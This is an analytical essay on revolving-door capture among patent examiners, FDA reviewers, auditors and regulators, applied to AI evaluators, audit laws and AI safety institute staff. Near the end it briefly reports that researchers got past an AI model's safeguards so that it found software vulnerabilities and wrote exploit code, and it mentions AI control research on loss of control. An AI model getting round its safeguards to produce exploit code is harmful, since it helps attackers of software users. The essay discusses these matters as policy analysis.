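Firms in the same ZIP code got more than half as much leniency as the actual employer. All three grant figures are statistically significant, but the citation figures for firms in the same ZIP code are not.

In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann call this leniency towards firms that didn't hire the examiner "somewhat stronger evidence" of capture than the result for actual employers. The result for actual employers could also arise because a firm might choose to hire an examiner who had happened to be lenient towards it. That wouldn't explain leniency towards firms that didn't hire the examiner.

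Friendships could still cluster by location. Almost half of the examiners who became practitioners stayed in the Washington area, where many patent lawyers presumably know each other and move between neighbouring firms. An examiner might also simply like a particular city, such as Chicago, and the people there.

Examiners tend to take jobs near their old college, which they chose before joining the USPTO. Those who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old college, while those who stayed at the USPTO showed no such pattern. If old college friends or local loyalty explained the leniency, the stayers should have shown it too. The comparison is imperfect because examiners who leave and return to the area may have been more attached to it all along.

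The other test compares years of strong and weak private-sector job growth. Private firms hired about three times as many examiners in a strong year such as 2005 as in 2009. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in strong years and 7.4 in weak ones. Tabakovic and Wollmann wrote in a 2018 column, *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, that it disappeared during the dot-com bust and the Great Recession. The 7.4-point average, from a later revision of the paper, suggests that it shrinks in weak years but doesn't usually vanish. Either way, a job-seeker has less reason to please firms that aren't hiring, while it is hard to see why an examiner's friendships or fondness for Chicago would weaken in a recession.

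### Could expertise explain it?

An examiner who finds engines more exciting than semiconductors might grant more engine patents and then join a firm that specialises in engines. Tabakovic and Wollmann reply that examiners rarely see more than one kind of technology because art units are so narrow.

That deals with most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. They cite research by Righi and Simcoe, which found that examiners specialise in particular technologies, though not in applications that are especially valuable or easy to grant. Suppose one examiner in the disk-drive unit knows far more about motors than the others. A law firm with several motor manufacturers as clients might get more patents from this examiner, who understands the inventions, and would have a good reason to hire the examiner. Adjusting for the examiner's and the firm's averages doesn't remove the effect of a good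 match between the two.

The rest of the evidence makes me doubt that this explains much. Patents that an expert granted on their merits should not have fewer citations, and the expert would know just as much about motors in a recession. When Tabakovic and Wollmann restricted the sample to firms that had hired at least one examiner, most of which are large patent practices, the strictest estimate fell only from 8.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

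They also consider whether examiners might learn to admire a firm from its applications. An examiner who happened to receive several excellent applications from one firm would grant them and might then want to work there. But the big patent firms' reputations are already well known, and the low citation counts again fit this explanation poorly.

The study provides less evidence on whether leniency helped examiners get jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann say it need not be the main factor in who gets hired. But examiners behaved as if it would help, which is enough to distort their decisions. This can happen without a firm offering anything, because an examiner only has to avoid annoying people they may soon ask for a job.

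The study can't measure the revolving door's total effect, because it mostly compares how the same examiners treated different firms. If the prospect of a law-firm job made examiners work harder on every application, these comparisons would miss it. The citations offer a hint of this. Excluding those involving future and prospective employers, patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. Examiners who later left also had a grant rate about 4.5 percentage points higher for firms in general. Tabakovic and Wollmann are cautious about interpreting either difference, since people who leave may differ from people who stay in many ways.

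### Where cancer-drug reviewers went

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) help decide whether a company may sell a new drug. In *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers*, a 2016 research letter in *The BMJ*, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad of Oregon Health & Science University identified 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. To trace the reviewers' careers, they searched government staff records, LinkedIn, a database of medical papers and company websites between December 2015 and February 2016.

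According to Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, 27 of the 55 reviewers were still at the FDA and 26 had left (the article doesn't account for the other two). Of the 26 who left, 15 had gone to work or consult for the drug industry, which is 27% of the 55. Bien and Prasad could not find out where eight reviewers were working. If all eight had gone to industry, the share would be 42%.

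Bien and Prasad counted job moves but didn't test whether the 15 had been easier on drug companies than their colleagues had, so the figures are compatible with leniency, rigour or no effect. Prasad told The Scientist's *Q&A* that the chance of an industry job "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable", but the analysis found no impropriety. Gizmodo described a 2018 investigation by the journal *Science*, which found that many former FDA employees had gone on to work for or advise companies whose drugs they had overseen. That is more troubling than a move to the industry in general, but it doesn't show whether they had reviewed those drugs leniently.

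Research on the decisions themselves is scarce. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, searched more than 10,000 records for peer-reviewed studies of such factors and found only 15. They sorted the influences examined in those studies into five categories, none of which was the revolving door.

### Drug reviewers' decisions

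*The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, does measure decisions. It falls outside that search because it is not a peer-reviewed publication. The dissertation links the careers of 724 FDA reviewers to 1,121 drugs that the agency approved between 2009 and 2019. Of these reviewers, 142 later joined drug companies that had applied to the FDA during the period.

Yang compared applications from the same company and found that reviewers who later left were no more likely than other reviewers to be on a team that approved a drug without first rejecting it. But their reviews took 2.9% longer, or about 15 days on average, and the drugs they reviewed went on to have more reports of adverse events, such as side effects. Yang interprets the longer reviews as a sign of effort and the additional reports as a sign of leniency.

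The two results came from reviewers at different levels of seniority. Among junior reviewers, those who later left took longer than those who stayed, but their drugs did not have more adverse events. Among senior reviewers, those who left took no longer, but their drugs did have more adverse events. Yang's explanation is that junior reviewers have time to show how thorough they are but little power to do a favour, while senior reviewers have that power but lack the time to show thoroughness.

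Only 32 of Yang's 7,352 observations, each pairing one reviewer with one application, involve a company that later hired the reviewer, so Yang borrowed the location tests from Tabakovic and Wollmann. Among reviewers who later left for industry, reviews took longer and drugs had more adverse events when the drug company was close to the reviewer's first industry employer or old college. As with patents, reviewers who had not left for drug companies showed no such pattern around their old colleges.

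This fits the idea that reviewers behave differently towards prospective employers, but it is much weaker evidence than the patent study. A drug review is a team decision. The median team in the sample has six reviewers, who share one review time and one count of adverse events, so it is difficult to tell which reviewer was responsible. Senior FDA officials can also overrule the team. Forrest and colleagues recount that one did so in 2016 to approve eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy.

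The FDA also doesn't assign drugs to reviewers at random, as far as Yang's account shows. If reviewers who later left tended to get complicated drugs, their reviews would take longer and the drugs might well have more side effects, even if the reviewers weren't trying to impress or please anyone. Yang partly addresses this problem by controlling for the type of drug, its special designations and the number of Medicare patients who took it. The split between junior and senior reviewers also counts against this explanation, since complicated drugs should produce both effects in both groups.

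The sample contains only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, because the agency keeps other applications confidential. A reviewer who kept a dangerous drug off the market would get no credit for it in these data.

A slow review also might not appeal to an employer. Yang cites an estimate that each day's delay costs a drug company about $1 million, so an extra 15 days would cost it about $15 million. A junior reviewer who caused that delay while hoping for a job there would need the company to value thoroughness despite the loss.

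Former reviewers seem to help the companies that hire them. Companies that employed people with more senior FDA experience were more likely to get a drug approved at the first attempt, but the drug was not clearly safer. More junior experience was associated with fewer adverse events. Yang finds no evidence that former reviewers influenced their old colleagues, but the results for senior staff could reflect either influence or skill at preparing an application.

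### Why patent firms and defence firms reward different things

In deHaan and colleagues' study, most SEC lawyers who left for private practice joined law firms, as the patent examiners did, but those who joined specialist defence firms had tougher records. The type of employer therefore can't explain the difference between the two groups, which probably depends on whom toughness harms and who can observe it.

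A defence firm loses little when someone it later hires has been tough on another firm's client, whereas a patent firm has often had its own applications reviewed by the examiner it hires. Rejections bring the patent firm some extra work, because the client pays more in fees for each reply to the examiner. But clients are paying to get patents, and Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that grants justify the firm's large fees.

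Toughness is also easier to admire in court, where the SEC lawyer has an opponent and often an audience. In a patent examination, only the examiner argues against the applicant, so no one else involved has a reason to object if the examiner is lenient. Later lawsuits over patents are rare and mostly settle. Citations take years to accumulate, and even then a low count proves nothing about the examiner who granted the patent. Tabakovic and Wollmann needed data on a million applications to find the pattern.

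Toughness therefore does little to get a patent examiner's skill noticed and causes a lot of resentment, much as it does for an AI evaluator whose findings are redacted.

The result for nearby firms also shows a weakness in rules that depend on knowing the next employer. FDA employees about to leave are supposed to recuse themselves from matters that affect their new employer. BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center* notes that this may only work if the official already has an employer in mind. A look-back review has a similar gap because it begins when someone joins a company they judged. Neither rule would catch an examiner who was lenient with five firms in Chicago and then joined a sixth.

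## Auditors hired by their clients and the one-year waiting rule

Auditors check the accounts of companies that pay them, and many later go to work for one of those companies. Under US law, if an auditor takes one of several senior jobs at a client too soon, the audit firm has to give up the client. This rule doesn't involve finding out where an auditor hopes to work next.

### What Congress did after Enron

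Large audit firms train far more accountants than they promote to partner, so most auditors eventually leave. Clients are obvious employers because they have seen the auditors' work and need people who can prepare accounts.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and a number of his colleagues had come from Andersen. Andersen's auditors were checking the work of former colleagues, and some may have hoped to follow them to Enron. A professional standard issued in 2000 had relied on precautions, such as having someone from outside the team review the next audit. Congress went further in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

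Section 206 of the Act covers a company's chief executive, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer and controller (who runs the day-to-day accounting), and anyone in an equivalent post. An audit firm may not audit a company if one of these people worked for the firm and took part in auditing the company, in any capacity, during the year before the audit began. The individual auditor can still legally take the job, but the firm then loses the work and the company has to find another audit firm, so both have a reason to delay the move.

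The SEC's 2003 rules widened the list of posts to include any with influence over the financial statements, including those of directors, the treasurer and the general counsel. According to a Federalist Society summary, the wait applies to the lead audit partner, the concurring partner (who reviews the lead partner's decisions) and audit team members who did more than a minimum amount of work. The SEC set that minimum at ten hours.

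The wait can be much longer than a year, because the SEC counts in audit cycles, which run from one annual report to the next. An auditor has to wait a full cycle after the last one they worked on. Suppose a company files its annual report on 1 March every year. An auditor who stops work on 28 February 2026 can join the company in March 2027. One who stops a month later has already started on the next cycle and has to wait until March 2028.

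The rule would probably have made little difference at Enron. Causey joined in 1991, ten years before the collapse, so a one-year wait would only have delayed him until about 1992. Sherron Watkins, the executive who warned Enron's chairman about the accounts in August 2001, had also worked at Andersen. Section 206 also doesn't require anyone to re-examine the audits a person worked on before leaving, as a look-back review would.

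### Whether former auditors weaken audits

Most research on former auditors looks at accruals, the part of a company's profit that has not yet shown up as cash. If a company sells goods in December and gets paid in January, the sale counts towards December's profit. Accruals involve a lot of judgement, so managers can use them to flatter the results. The Jones model, a standard method in accounting research, predicts a company's accruals from its sales growth and its property and equipment:

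Accruals ÷ assets = a ÷ assets + b × (change in sales ÷ assets) + c × (property and equipment ÷ assets) + residual

The residual, which researchers call abnormal accruals, is the part of accruals that the model doesn't predict. If a company with $100 million in assets has accruals of $5 million and the model predicts $3 million, its abnormal accruals are $2 million, or 2% of assets.

Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, applied this model to company accounts from 1998 and 1999. Companies with an officer or director who had been a partner at their current audit firm had larger abnormal accruals than other companies, after controls for other likely causes. This was true of signed accruals, where a higher figure means higher reported profit, and of unsigned accruals, which measure the distance from the prediction in either direction.

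The auditors may have trusted their former partner too much. But the study compares different companies, and a company with complicated accounts has good reason to hire a former audit partner and may well have unusual accruals anyway. A link with former partners in general also doesn't show that a one-year wait would help, since people who left the audit firm long ago can still have friends there.

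Another way to judge an audit is by its conclusion. Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, studied executives who had previously worked for their company's audit firm. In 71.3% of cases, the executive had moved from the audit firm to its client. In the rest, the company had hired the executive's former firm as its auditor. Companies with either kind of tie were significantly more likely to get a clean opinion, in which the auditor expresses no reservations about the accounts.

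Some executives joined a company before it hired their former audit firm. They can't have won their jobs by going easy on the company's accounts, because their old firm wasn't yet the company's auditor. The remaining possible explanations are loyalty between former colleagues, executives choosing a firm they expected to be accommodating, or the companies having better accounts. Section 206 would not normally cover these executives, because they had not recently audited the company.

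Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005), in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management*, studied companies that hired finance executives directly from their audit firm, which is closer to what section 206 restricts. They found little sign that these companies managed their earnings more aggressively. But Geiger (2002) had enclosed a paper with the opposite result in a December 2002 letter to the SEC. In that paper, companies that hired finance staff from their current auditor had larger unsigned abnormal accruals than companies that recruited elsewhere. Geiger wrote that this supported the new restriction, although the paper could not test whether the restriction would work.

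It is unclear whether the 2005 article is a later version of that paper in which the finding no longer appears, or a separate study that made a similar comparison and got a different result. Either way, any effect on accruals is probably not very robust.

Investors did seem to worry about recent moves. *Investor perceptions of the earnings quality consequences of hiring an affiliated auditor* measured how strongly share prices reacted to earnings news before and after companies hired finance executives, using hires from before the Act. The measure is the coefficient b in

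Share price change = a + b × unexpected earnings

If investors trust a company's earnings less, good news should move the price less, so b should fall. It fell after companies hired someone who had recently worked for their auditor, but not after they hired someone who hadn't. This finding is the best support for a waiting period among these studies because it is about recent employment. However, b reflects what investors believed, and they could have been wrong about the quality of the audits.

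The job that the former auditor takes also seems to matter. Christensen, Omer, Shelley and Wong studied former partners on the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor. According to UC Davis, where Wong works, the researchers concluded that these former partners are likely to improve audits, because the committee wants reliable accounts and a former partner knows how the audit firm works. The SEC's one-year wait also applies to chief financial officers, but they prepare the accounts and may benefit from making them look good.

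### What regulators give up to keep their options open

A waiting period makes a later job less valuable, but how much people care about this is hard to measure. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) measures it using the payroll records of 22 million US federal employees.

Federal law imposes extra restrictions only on officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). For a year after leaving, they may not contact their old agency to influence it on someone else's behalf, or represent or advise foreign entities. These restrictions are much milder than the rule for bank examiners. During that year, a former SEC lawyer can join a defence firm and advise colleagues behind the scenes, but can't write to SEC staff or sit in a meeting with them.

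If officials care about their future jobs, unusually many should earn just under the threshold. Suppose you would expect, from the rest of the pay scale, 100 officials in the band just below it and 100 in the band just above. If there are 140 below and 60 above, about 40 have probably kept their pay down on purpose.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant clustering of this kind at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of regulators there respond to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay. That is 7.4% of the average salary, as the paper's introduction makes clear, although the abstract calls it a share of the regulators' "wage potential". It is about 3.7% of a $172,400 salary. This evidence comes from people paid near the threshold, so it is a less reliable guide to junior staff.

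Several checks suggest that the clustering is deliberate. The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and significant clustering appeared there only afterwards. Earlier in their careers, officials who clustered below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, but they accepted fewer promotions as they approached it. They were also more likely to leave government and, if they left, to become lobbyists. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff kept their salaries below a similar threshold, 75% of a member's salary, above which they could not lobby their former employers for a year.

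After the SEC's exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the threshold had less valuable outside options, and their enforcement activity increased. If the hope of a private-sector job had been making them tougher, you would expect enforcement to fall. The increase supports the rent-seeking hypothesis and seems to conflict with the tough court records that deHaan and colleagues found among lawyers who joined specialist defence firms.

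The two results may still be compatible. The restriction limits a former official's contact with the agency, so it mainly reduces the value of connections. A defence firm could still pay as much for skill in court. The SEC also began pursuing minor violations more often in late 2013, which could explain the increase if it changed the work of highly paid lawyers more than that of their colleagues.

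Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with clustering issued fewer rules and imposed less paperwork than other agencies. That is weak evidence of leniency, because an agency that issues fewer rules may have less to regulate.

They used their estimates to model what would happen if the restriction changed:

| Change to the one-year restriction | Leniency | Supply of people willing to work in government |
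|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | Falls 0.5% | Falls 0.13% |
| Abolish it | Rises 1.7% | Rises 0.2% |

In a summary of another version of the paper, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, abolishing the restriction raises leniency by almost 3% and the supply of staff by only 0.07%. The exact figures evidently depend on the details of the model, but the effect on recruitment is tiny in both versions.

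A ban on joining a developer could still hurt AI evaluators' employers more than the federal restriction hurts government agencies. The federal restriction lets people take the job, and many officials can avoid it by earning slightly less, which would not get an evaluator out of an outright ban. Far fewer people can test frontier models than can do ordinary government work, so losing a handful of recruits would also matter more.

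### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The state House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main safety requirements. These include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The arrangement closely resembles a financial audit, since the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor mostly checks the developer's own procedures.

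The Act prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't restrict recent employment, job offers or later jobs. An engineer could leave a developer in December and audit it in January, or lead the audit in January and join the developer in February.

The auditor's report must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, and describe how the auditor manages conflicts. But the Act doesn't define a conflict of interest, so auditors may disclose different things. A careful auditor would presumably include an employee's job talks with the developer, while another might list only investments. The ban on financial interests refers to the auditing organisation, so it is unclear whether it also applies to shares that an individual auditor kept from an old job at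 the developer.

The list of names could still be useful. The developer has to publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. If the names are not redacted, outsiders could trace where the auditors go next and compare their reports, much as Cornaggia and colleagues did with rating analysts. But with only a few large developers and one audit each per year, it would take a long time to collect enough cases to detect a bias.

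### European rules for evaluators

The EU has separate rules for evaluators whom developers hire and for experts whom the European Commission appoints. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to use independent external evaluators. The code defines these as people or organisations who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and who reach their conclusions free from its control. It calls for "suitable conflict of interest policies", but its definition doesn't mention past or future jobs. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still asking for advice on what independence should require, in its *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop on the subject.

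A strict rule that disqualified most people with relevant experience might lead to less external testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the code lets developers go without an external evaluator if they cannot find a qualified one after reasonable efforts.

A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms, advises the European Commission. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, and update the declaration when circumstances change. A pending job offer seems to count as such an interest, although the rules don't mention job offers. Members can join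 a developer the day after their term ends.

The Commission can also appoint experts, from this panel or elsewhere, to test a particular model on its behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider any contracts between the expert and a provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared personnel and other ties. This should include a recent job, but the Commission only has to consider it, so former employees of the developer aren't automatically excluded. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent for the whole appointment, but nothing limits the jobs they can take afterwards.

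Uuk (2026) had asked for such a limit in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. The proposal would have made experts wait 12 months after their appointment before working for any provider of general-purpose models, so that they could not write favourable assessments to win a job. The final regulation added the declaration of interests that Uuk also wanted, but left out the waiting period.

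Uuk was more lenient about people coming from developers. Because so few people are qualified, Uuk proposed ignoring their past ties until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify a person. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked for drug companies in the previous three years.

Under the 2026 regulation, a developer facing a possible fine can hire outside lawyers and technical experts to inspect the Commission's evidence. If any of them joins the developer or a competitor during the investigation or the following three years, both that person and the developer must tell the Commission. The rule is meant to protect other companies' confidential documents, but the Commission could easily ask its own experts to report such moves too, since a job offer might have affected their judgement.

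| People covered | Recent jobs at the developer | Job offers | Later jobs at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company auditors under section 206 | Not restricted | Not restricted | Audit firm loses the client if an auditor takes a senior post too soon |
| AI auditors in Illinois | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Evaluators hired under the EU code | Left to conflict policies | Left to conflict policies | Left to conflict policies |
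| EU scientific panel | Not excluded automatically | Probably have to be declared | Barred during the term only |
| Experts testing models for the Commission | Considered, for at least 12 months back | Probably have to be declared | No limit after the appointment |

### A one-year wait for an AI evaluator

A year covers one annual audit in accounting, but it can cover many releases in AI. Suppose an evaluator finished testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1 December 2024 and wanted to join Anthropic, but had to wait a year. During that time Anthropic released new models on six dates:

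- Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025
- Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May
- Claude Opus 4.1 in August
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September
- Claude Haiku 4.5 in October
- Claude Opus 4.5 in November

By the end of the wait, the evaluator's knowledge of the old team's tests would be fairly out of date, so it would be less useful in helping Anthropic pass them. The evaluator's technical skills would also suffer if they had spent the year on unrelated work.

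The pay an evaluator loses because of the waiting rule depends on what they can do in the meantime. In an invented example, the evaluator earns $200,000 and any developer would pay them $400,000.

| During the year, the evaluator | Earns | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Joins another developer | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Stays in the old job but doesn't test Anthropic's models | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Has no paid work | Nothing | $400,000 |

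A ban covering only the developer whose models the evaluator tested leaves all three options open, while Uuk's proposal would remove the first. The figures also exclude shares, which can be a large part of the pay a developer offers and may cost the company more to grant a year later if its value has risen.

The narrow ban also keeps more of the incentive to be accurate, which is why Kempf favoured one for rating analysts. But it is harder to apply to people who test every major developer's models, because it would bar them from the whole industry for a year.

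Copying section 206 unchanged would work badly. Most evaluators who join developers become researchers, so a rule limited to top executives would miss them. If the rule also covered researchers, each hire could bar the evaluator's old organisation from testing the developer's models for a year. In the example, that organisation would have missed six releases, and few others could take its place.

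The developer could even use such a rule to get rid of an evaluator it disliked, by hiring one of the evaluator's staff. This isn't much of a worry in accounting, where a company can already replace its auditor, but it would be a serious flaw where a government chooses the evaluator.

A restriction on contact, like the one for senior federal officials, would avoid these problems. The evaluator could join Anthropic immediately on full pay but would have to stay out of Anthropic's dealings with the evaluator's former organisation for a year. That would limit the evaluator's influence over former colleagues, though it would do little to stop someone going easy on Anthropic to get the job.

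## Staff moves at the British and American AI safety institutes

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, now works for Anthropic, whose models the institute tested. Before her appointment in February 2024, she advised President Biden on economic policy. An official told TIME that she had worked on his executive order on AI from the beginning. Over the next year she oversaw agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump took office. Concordia, a nonprofit that organises policy summits, lists her as Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments.

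There is no public evidence that Kelly favoured Anthropic. OpenAI got the same kind of agreement, and as a Biden adviser she had an obvious reason to leave when the presidency changed hands. Her new job doesn't involve testing models. Still, she had negotiated with Anthropic on the government's behalf and later went to work for it. A few other people have also moved between developers and the institutes.

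### Who else has moved

| Person | Post at an institute | Link to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | US director, 2024–25 | Joined Anthropic afterwards |
| Paul Christiano | US head of AI safety, from 2024 | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |
| Collin Burns | US director for four days in April 2026 | Came from Anthropic, and OpenAI before that |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK research director, then chief scientist, from 2024 | Came from Google DeepMind, and OpenAI before that |
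| Jade Leung | UK chief technology officer | Came from OpenAI |
| Tomek Korbak | UK researcher | Came from Anthropic and left for OpenAI |

Most of these people came from developers. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on aligning language models, then founded the nonprofit from which METR later split off. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* announced that he would be in charge of designing tests for dangerous capabilities. By then he had been out of OpenAI for about three years, much longer than any of the waiting periods for auditors or bank examiners.

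Burns moved from Anthropic to the US institute without a gap. His LinkedIn profile showed him at Anthropic from December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He started at the institute on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of his work for Anthropic, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). A Commerce Department official gave a milder account, telling Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through onboarding.

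This looks more like a political quarrel than a concern about capture. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Officials trying to keep out people with ties to developers would presumably have objected to Burns's time at OpenAI too, but the reports mention only Anthropic.

Recusal is the usual way to handle a conflict of interest involving a recent employer. US federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving a company they worked for in the past year, unless an ethics official authorises them to take part. A junior tester can simply be given another company's model. Recusal would have suited Burns badly, because the institute was assessing Anthropic's Mythos at the time, and a director recused from that assessment would have missed some of the most important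 work.

His replacement, Chris Fall, came from the research nonprofit MITRE and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, director of the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would stand in.

Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. He left DeepMind for the UK institute in December 2023 and started there the following April. At first he mostly advised on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and later he worked across most of the research teams. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit in California. Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, has also been the prime minister's AI adviser.

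Korbak is the only person in the table who moved in both directions. At the UK institute he worked on AI control, the effort to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to. He then joined OpenAI, which dismissed him and two other safety researchers in October 2026.

This table is certainly incomplete. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither institute publishes a list of where its staff go next. Senior appointments make the news, but a junior tester's move to a developer may appear only on LinkedIn, so the table can't show how common moves between the institutes and developers are, or which direction is more common.

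It also overstates how much the institutes rely on developers for leaders. Henry de Zoete, who became director of the UK institute in August 2026, was a government adviser and had founded a start-up that helped people with household bills, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

Irving's account of his time in government, *Reflections on AISI*, offers a little evidence about the assumptions people bring from a developer. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside a company. He now calls that "a bad take" and attributes it partly to his "AI lab blinders". He thinks safety teams at developers choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

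That is close to a first-hand description of cultural capture, although it concerns which research is worth doing, not whether a particular model is safe. His view changed after he moved, which suggests the effect can wear off. But this is one person's recollection, and someone whose view had never changed would have had no reason to write about it.

### The pay gap

In 2025 the UK institute advertised research jobs in five pay bands, from £65,000 to £145,000. It reaches those figures by adding a large technical allowance to ordinary civil-service pay. The US government's main pay scale stops at $197,200 in 2026.

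Developers pay much more than the institutes. Anthropic's advertised salaries for researchers in the United States typically started at around $300,000 in 2025. That December, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness to run its work on testing for dangerous capabilities and guarding against them.

| Job | Yearly salary | In dollars, at $1.32 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, lowest research band | £65,000–£75,000 | $86,000–$99,000 |
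| UK institute, highest research band | £145,000 | $191,000 |
| US government, top of the main pay scale | $197,200 | $197,200 |
| Anthropic, researcher in the US | From about $300,000 | From about $300,000 |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 plus equity | $555,000 plus equity |

A researcher at the top of the British scale would gain about $109,000 a year by taking a job at the bottom of Anthropic's range. The gap between the top of the US scale and the OpenAI post is about $358,000, though this comparison is a bit unfair because few testers could get that job. Developers may also pay less in London than in the United States. Neither figure includes equity, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing developer.

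The pay gap also affects who joins an institute. Irving and Burns presumably took large pay cuts to go into government, so people like them may care less about money than the average researcher. A 25-year-old who joins mainly for experience could be quite different. The older evidence on patent examiners suggests that people early in their careers deserve as much attention as directors.

### What the institutes can do to a developer

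Neither institute can fine a developer. The British government set up its institute without legislation, so the institute has relied on developers for access. The US institute has had three names since 2023 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research.

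A 2025 mandate calls for voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying of AI, "And we're not going to regulate it."

An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept to this approach. It set up a voluntary framework to give the government early access to the most capable models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

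Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nonetheless imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

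Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively a licensing regime. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the bureau that handles export controls told Congress that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was required. So the institute cannot impose formal penalties itself, but its parent department can shut down a company's best product almost overnight.

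A harsh finding from the US institute could now contribute to a ban, whereas before June 2026 it might have embarrassed a developer or delayed a release. A developer therefore has more to gain from a friendly evaluator, which strengthens the case for the rent-seeking hypothesis, but it also has more reason to hire someone who can find a serious flaw before the government does.

### Where leniency could hide

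An institute that can't pass or fail a model could still go easy on a developer by limiting its tests, softening the wording of its results or withholding them.

Evaluators have the most room for judgement about what to test when experts disagree about the danger. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving contrasts the institute's work on biological weapons with its work on loss of control. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon and have built safeguards against it, so the institute can try to break them. There is far less agreement about whether AI systems could escape human control. When the institute began its research on AI control, no developer had defences, so its researchers had to simulate some and attack those. If an evaluator breaks a safeguard, the result is hard to argue with, but if an evaluator decides that a disputed danger isn't worth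 testing this month, there is no result for anyone to check.

In the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic wrote that researchers from the US institute had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That may well be true. Anthropic reports that its new safeguard blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities anyway. But the public knows the institute's judgement only from Anthropic. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how many attacks the researchers tried, how long they had, or whether "extraordinarily strong" was their phrase.

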